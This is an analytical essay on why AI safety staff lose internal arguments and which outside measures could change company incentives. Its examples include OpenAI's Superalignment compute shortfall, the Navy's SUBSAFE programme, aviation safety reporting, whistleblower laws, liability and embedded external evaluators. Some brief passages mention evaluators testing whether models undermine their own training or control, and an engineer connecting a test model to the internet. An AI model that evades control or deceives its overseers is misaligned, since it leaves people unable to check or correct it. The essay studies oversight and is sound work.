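Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups asked people who did "responsible AI" work, such as checking products for unfairness, what happened to their findings. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said their employers dealt with harms mainly after outside pressure, such as bad press. Some did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

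Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found three obstacles. Companies prioritised product launches, ethics was hard to express in the metrics they rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that staff relied on. As a result, staff took a personal risk when they raised a problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict the first two obstacles.

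For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues looked beyond specialists, surveying 115 software engineers and interviewing 21. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not get their concerns resolved, because they feared for their jobs or because the company's incentives worked against them. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need the power to act on problems as well as training in how to spot them.

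Martelaro and colleagues found in interviews that some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later hold them responsible for having known. One systems engineer complained that colleagues kept details from the safety team because they thought the team was not "technical enough". A consultant said that some companies carried out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer recruits. In a company like that, a bigger safety department might keep recruits happy without making the systems safer.

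These studies are better at showing how safety staff lose arguments than how often they lose them. People who have met obstacles in their work are probably more likely to agree to discuss them. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal contacts, to get eight interviews, and two of the eight wanted to see the questions first. The studies also mostly concern ordinary product teams, where a responsible-AI worker had less standing than a safety researcher now has at a frontier company.

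By 2026 some safety researchers at frontier companies were describing a different obstacle. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton does not complain that managers ignored the team. On this account, many safety researchers want to do right but feel that their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. A larger safety team would have more influence over its own managers but none over the company's rivals.

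Benton left to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. One person's reasons for leaving are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they suggest that a safety team can have its managers' attention and still have too little power.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Safety researchers at AI companies need computing power to run experiments, and managers decide how much they get. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

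*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received anything close to that share. The team's computing power came out of a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

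Nobody had defined OpenAI's promise, so it is hard to say how badly the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the New Yorker's figure uses the same total, the team received far too little under the first reading and well under the required amount under the second, but was on schedule under the third. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before it could reach the fourth year.

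The refused requests are stronger evidence than the percentages, because managers turned the team down while it was using a small fraction of the computing power the company had publicly announced. The sources were anonymous and most had reason to be aggrieved, but Jan Leike, who had led the team, said under his own name that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

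More engineers would not have solved the team's shortage of computing power, because adding 25 researchers without adding chips would have halved each person's share. The team published research on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Safety research by AI systems

AI systems now do some safety research, which could make a count of human staff much less informative. A company short of safety engineers can run more copies of a model. But those copies need chips, so the managers who allocate computing power would also decide how large the safety workforce is. If Superalignment had worked this way, each refusal of computing power would also have stopped the team from adding workers.

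Automating research also doesn't speed up the decisions that follow from it. Suppose a company produces a new model every 20 weeks. Its safety team needs 10 weeks to test each one, and its executives need 3 weeks to read the results, argue about them and decide. The process takes 13 weeks, so it finishes before the next model arrives. Now suppose that automation makes both development and testing ten times as fast. A new model arrives every 2 weeks and testing takes 1 week, but the executives still need 3. They can keep up only by slowing development, deciding on several models at once or spending less time on each.

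The company could let an AI system make some of the decisions, but that would give part of its stop authority to the kind of system it is trying to check. Whether the executives have enough time to make the decisions themselves depends on what the company speeds up besides safety research. If it automates only safety research and keeps developing new models at the old speed, testing takes 1 week in every 20, and the executives have plenty of time to think.

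### Staying, and threatening to leave

Supporters of hiring can reasonably reply that expert staff do not need a formal veto if the company cannot do without them. A large group of safety engineers also changes what colleagues regard as normal, so that skipping a test becomes embarrassing and anyone who objects is less isolated.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how staff influence frontier AI companies. The best AI researchers are so scarce that a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including a transparency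 bill in Illinois and a bill on independent audits in California.

OpenAI instead attributes its policy positions to how quickly its own technology is advancing. Curi points out that executives also had a growing political backlash to consider. These victories concern donations and legislation. The closest thing to a launch that staff stopped is the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which followed concerns from OpenAI's researchers.

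This kind of power comes from scarcity, so hiring can weaken it. Suppose replacing a researcher costs a company $5 million and delaying a launch by a month costs $50 million. One researcher who threatens to resign will not change the date, but eleven together might. If the company trains enough people to reduce the cost of a replacement to $1 million, it would take more than 50. The elite researchers in Curi's account are also valuable mostly because they can make models more capable. A safety engineer whose departure would speed up the next launch has much less leverage.

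A company can also make leaving more expensive. Kahn reports that in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, anyone thinking of resigning in protest had to consider that they might lose money they had already earned.

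Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, thinks safety-minded staff should stop threatening to leave frontier AI companies and actually leave. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also admits to years of motivated reasoning about his own research, believing what he needed to believe to continue. Somebody with a well-paid and interesting job in AI safety has the same temptation to overestimate how much good it does.

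Bengio also has an interest in the matter. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join the work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so he could offer at least some readers an alternative.

The obvious drawback of his advice is that a person can resign in protest only once. Before the Superalignment team closed, it lost Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led it with Leike. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after he helped remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. One source insisted that the shortage of computing power began before that dispute, so Sutskever's presence had not solved the problem.

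Departures also change who judges the risk. If a researcher who estimates a 10% chance of a serious failure resigns, and the managers who estimate 2% stay, the company will base its next decision on the lower estimate. Bengio would reply that the company was already relying on the managers' estimate before the researcher left.

Companies' influence on safety researchers may be stronger than it looks, because a company's hiring can quieten even people it has not hired. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that people who care about AI safety put too much effort into influencing companies from within and too little into holding them to account in public. Douglas writes that junior researchers hesitate to criticise companies where they might want to work, and has heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a job at one. These are impressions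 rather than data, but they are what Holmström's theory of career concerns would predict.

A safety engineer who can delay a launch, or whose warnings reach the people who can, gives up a lot of influence by leaving, while one whose work mostly makes the next model easier to sell gives up little. A less worried successor may also use the influence over launches less. Where engineers go matters too, because regulators and outside evaluators need the same few hundred experts that the companies do. At METR, Benton can examine several companies' systems but will depend on those companies for access.

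## Measures that change incentives, and how well they work

At the emergency-call company, the product manager could skip the replay test without anyone else's agreement and still collect the bonus. A tester who complained to the city might have lost their job. The company could have required a second signature or changed the terms of the bonus, and a law could have protected the tester.

### How the US Navy certifies submarines

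On 10 April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind exposed to sea pressure. During its last period in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the understanding that testing would not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggests that the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints.

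Two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. SUBSAFE divides power between separate offices. A programme manager controls cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the safety requirements, which the programme manager cannot waive. Another office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the certifying official must also hear and discuss any dissent.

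The Navy certifies work only if it has signed records of each weld, test and inspection, which it calls objective quality evidence. Even work done well is not certified without them. Under such a rule, the emergency-call company's sales director could still promise an update by Monday, but the product manager could no longer earn a bonus by skipping the test, because the update could not go out without the results.

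Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003, but it lost one. Luck cannot plausibly explain such a large difference. Better submarines might explain part of it, since the comparison includes boats built before the First World War.

The one loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan and NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, both state that Scorpion was not certified, though accounts of its status conflict. In *Submiss*, Bradley (1999) cites an April 1968 memorandum in which the Navy did not expect full certification until 1974. The accounts may conflict partly because a reduced package of safety work allowed uncertified submarines to operate at shallower depths.

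The Navy created the SUBSAFE safety programme after the loss of Thresher, but operational pressure to keep submarines out of the shipyard led it to postpone Scorpion's remaining safety work. A normal overhaul took almost two years and cost more than $20 million, while Scorpion's last one took eight months and cost $3.2 million. The submarine left without a working emergency system for blowing water out of its tanks. A court of inquiry found that the missing safety work had played no part in the loss, and Sullivan also believed that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. Bradley thinks the postponed work may have left the crew unable to recover from flooding. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so neither view is certain.

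Certified submarines had problems too, and reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy responded with stronger audits and an independent safety office. It also makes staff listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Nancy Leveson told WHRO (2023) that SUBSAFE's success had become one of its biggest problems, because people who have never seen an accident find it hard to believe one could happen.

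SUBSAFE supports Hopkins's view that an organisation's structure shapes its attitudes, but an AI company would find the programme hard to copy in full. The Navy buys, certifies and operates its own submarines, and it has no competitors that could gain customers while a submarine waits for a weld. It also knows how to recognise a sound pipe joint, whereas nobody has an equally clear standard for a safe general-purpose model. An AI company could therefore certify that staff had run the agreed tests, but not that the tests were sufficient.

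### Safety management systems and pay

A safety management system can change decisions by making a named person responsible for a risk and requiring proof that someone dealt with it. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that well-implemented systems tended to be associated with better safety, but that few rigorous studies existed and there was little agreement on which parts mattered most. Companies that manage safety well may also implement such systems well, so the association does not prove that the systems caused the better safety.

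Such systems can also arrive too late. After the Tempe crash, Uber expected to take about five years to build one. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, points out that Uber's partner Volvo expected to deploy self-driving cars on a large scale in roughly the same time.

Pay is a more direct way to change what managers want, but its effect depends on choosing the right measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010. Its executives still received safety bonuses for that year, because their pay depended partly on the company-wide rate of recorded injuries, which was low. Transocean described 2010 as its best year for safety. After public criticism, senior executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

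A low injury rate had failed to predict an explosion, as at BP's Texas City refinery. Rewarding a low rate can also tempt managers to discourage reporting. Withholding a bonus after an accident can be a weak deterrent too. In the earlier example, hurrying a launch added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If the company took back the $50,000 bonus whenever a disaster happened, the manager's expected loss from hurrying would be only $100 (0.002 × $50,000).

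Paying the bonus only if all the required tests are complete works better, because a manager who skips one loses the whole $50,000. The company still needs someone independent to check the test records. It also has to keep updating the tests, or managers will earn their bonuses by passing tests that no longer find problems.

### Critics who mean it

Companies sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. Experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that this is a poor substitute for real disagreement. Small groups discussed a problem with one member who argued against the majority, either sincerely or in a role that everyone knew the experimenters had assigned. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with an assigned one, even when the assigned dissenter was known to believe the position they argued.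 In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

These were short discussions in which nobody's job or bonus was at stake, and the researchers counted ideas rather than accidents. Still, whoever runs a launch meeting can easily apply the result by asking testers to write down their doubts before anyone senior speaks. Kroll and colleagues also recommend rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. A company that does so has to accept that its critics will often be mistaken. Sincerity alone is not enough either, since nobody doubted that Boisjoly meant what he said the night before Challenger's launch, and the launch still went ahead.

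### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to share warnings about safety problems. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before passing on the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

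This encourages pilots to report by making silence riskier for them than honesty. The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it. It is much harder to establish how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. Since reporting is voluntary, reports may rise because people are more honest, even if flying is no more dangerous.

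Macrae argues that AI needs aviation's approach to learning from failure. Air accident investigators look for conditions that could cause another accident and leave blame to others. Macrae contrasts them with the "blade runners" of science fiction, who hunt down and destroy individual machines that misbehave. Applying this approach to AI would require an organisation that staff at rival companies trust, and protection for engineers who admit mistakes such as connecting a test model to the internet.

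California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. However, the company must first decide that an incident was critical. A confidential reporting system for individual staff could catch near misses that a company would prefer to call minor.

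### Protection for whistleblowers

An engineer may need to go to a regulator after trying every internal channel. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported and tell their directors about the reports.

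The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a salesperson who overhears something alarming or a contractor who tests the model. It also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that misjudged emergency calls could cause many deaths over many separate calls without any single incident reaching that threshold.

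The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees and prevent companies from using contracts to remove that protection. The European Union's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it protects reports of breaches of the law, so it may give little help to an employee who thinks a lawful launch is reckless.

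These laws all reduce the personal risk of speaking up, but that risk was not always the main reason people kept quiet. Fear of punishment does not seem to have kept Cruise's staff quiet, and Colleen Taylor's letter did not stop Robodebt. Protection is most useful when someone outside the company has both a reason to listen and the power to act.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators depended heavily on the companies they were judging. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.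 Many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone.

In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

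In October Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own risk assessors. The six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company.

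Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the removed information.

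OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each working on an agreed set of questions.

| Assessor | Company | Access | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Models, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on what they can see | Whether models try to undermine their own training or control |
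| Transluce | OpenAI | On site for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |

METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, also have agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work under the terms described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Without that explanation, readers could mistake a narrow inquiry for general approval. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the scope and conditions of its assessment before any results are in.

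Altman had promised employee-level access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced the company to admit them.

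Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for an agency with legal power over the bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has disclosed close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, because METR cannot stop a launch. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism.

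The assessors can still change decisions by making it more likely that outsiders will learn what a company knew. Cruise's lawyers could wait for regulators to ask about the dragging because nobody independent had been at the 6 am meeting. We don't yet know whether this works at an AI company, since neither Apollo's four months nor Transluce's six weeks had ended by early December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

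### Europe's rule on risk culture

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies should promote "a healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who explain the company's safety framework, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It also suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and checks on whether they use the reporting channels.

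The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. But it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use these powers before a model harms anyone, which makes them potentially stronger than a lawsuit. They are weakest during development, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers can argue over how far that exemption extends. Culture is also hard to enforce, because a company can produce a survey and a speech by its chief executive within a month. Evidence that a manager delayed a profitable launch because a junior employee objected would be much harder to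 fake.

### Permits for self-driving cars

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that federal regulators require every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that they evaluate each one. It also urged Arizona to make companies explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting a permit. An expert reviewing such an application from Uber could have asked who was checking the operators' videos.

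California already required permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles has used this power effectively. It took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's from freeways, before the lane-closure incidents had led to any reported injury. Waymo's nationwide pause after the ban is unusually direct evidence that an outside decision changed a company's behaviour. However, the department acted only after repeated incidents.

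Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, there was no driver to ticket. The regulator can now learn of minor violations through these notices, including violations for which the company pays no damages.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to bring fully into force in 2027, makes a company legally responsible for how its authorised self-driving cars drive. Someone sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself cannot be prosecuted for its driving, which reduces the risk of another moral crumple zone. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, and managers can be prosecuted as well as the company. This could apply if a company, like Cruise, showed the regulator only part of a video. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate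 incidents without assigning blame.

### The Autopilot verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

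In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter (Insurance Journal, 2026). Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

Tesla's Autopilot shut off if a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, but the driver could use it again after putting the car in park and then back into drive. One argument against Tesla concerned this lockout rule, which would have been easy to change. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver, McGee, had triggered the lockout 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the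 victims believed a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, which would make the rule an organisational cause. Tesla called the expert's opinion speculative. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, so he might have crashed the same way without Autopilot.

Liability is meant to change decisions by increasing *L*, the company's own loss from a failure. If Tesla's 33% share of the compensation was $42.6 million, the full harm was worth about $129 million. With punitive damages, Tesla owes nearly twice the full harm. Economists defend such awards when companies don't pay for some of the harm they cause. For example, a company that pays for only half of its accidents faces the right incentive if it pays double the harm each time.

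Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the appeal, lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times compensation. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million.

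The main objection is that such verdicts could make cars more dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups, argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more. The groups say that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions. Uber's engineers also struggled with false alarms. The argument is weaker when applied to the lockout, which needed no new sensor and could hardly have caused a rear-end collision.

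Tesla has changed how it handles lawsuits. Weeks after the verdict it settled two more cases over fatal crashes in California, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025), and Electrek describes further settlements in 2026. The terms are confidential. Settlements can still deter because they cost the company money, but they prevent other engineers and regulators from seeing evidence that a trial would have made public. There is less evidence that the verdict changed Tesla's cars. The company had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, after an NHTSA investigation.

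### Before the harm or after it

More than six years passed between the crash in Key Largo and the jury's verdict. By the time a court identifies a bad decision, the person who made it may have sold their shares and left the company.

| Measure | When it acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent certification | Before launch | Postponed requirements, or standards that miss the danger |
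| Pay that depends on completed tests | Before launch | False records or outdated tests |
| Sincere critics | Before launch | Managers who overrule them |
| Confidential incident reports | After a near miss | Staff who do not trust the system |
| Whistleblower protection | When someone sees a danger | Nobody with power who will act on the report |
| Embedded assessors | During development | Limited access and no power to stop |
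| Permits | Before use, and after violations | A regulator that learns of problems too late |
| EU enforcement | Before or after harm | Slow investigations and exemptions for research |
| Liability | After harm | Confidential causes, or a company that cannot pay |

Measures that take effect after harm can prevent it if companies expect them. This works reasonably well for car crashes, which are common enough for an insurer to price and small enough for a large company to pay for. It works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway. To prevent harm on that scale, someone needs the power to stop a launch or a training run beforehand. But such a check burdens every project, including the great majority that would have ended well.

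### The cost of more checks

Delaying a new system can lead to deaths when it is safer than what it replaces. According to Waymo's published crash figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a permit review delayed 10 million miles of city driving by these cars, and people drove those miles themselves instead, about 31 more injury crashes would result. The review would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. This is a good argument for short reviews and for restricting only the dangerous part of a service, as California did with freeways. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model when a review would delay its benefits by a month but its worst failure might be irreversible.

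Rules can also favour large companies. A compliance department that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $50 million. Established companies may welcome costly rules for this reason, so their support is poor evidence that a rule is good for the public. SB 53 limits its heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small companies, but one with enough computing power could still train a dangerous model.

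Good measures probably fail most often through paper compliance. Kroll and colleagues criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documents that nobody has shown to make a system safer. SUBSAFE also produces an enormous amount of paper, but a missing record stops the submarine from sailing. A useful test of any safety document is therefore to ask which decision different contents would have changed.

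### Agreements to slow down

None of these measures removes the pressure from competitors. If every frontier company slowed down together, none would fall behind, and in Gan's model a common limit on research reduced the risk far more than one company's restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that companies pace their development and, in a passage quoted by Gyges, described embedded evaluators as "the key step for verifiability". Fudenberg and Koh's model supports his emphasis on verification, because in it restraint is easier to sustain when each company can see that its rivals are also holding back.

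Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between AI companies to slow down, because it exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to do less. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public statements in favour of slowing down. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

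The subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides independently, and several executives can publicly support the same policy without having made a deal. An actual agreement would be at greater legal risk. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by telling the US Supreme Court that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The justification for an agreement to delay more capable models because racing is unsafe would sound similar.

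Agreements on narrower matters, such as sharing information about attacks or using a common safety test, are easier to defend, because companies can still compete on price and quality. A broad exemption from competition law would be riskier, since it could let the leading companies delay products, raise prices and keep out newcomers in the name of safety.

American law generally allows competitors to jointly ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully agree on among themselves. The staff who signed the July petition for an international framework asked for something of this kind. A public rule would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement.
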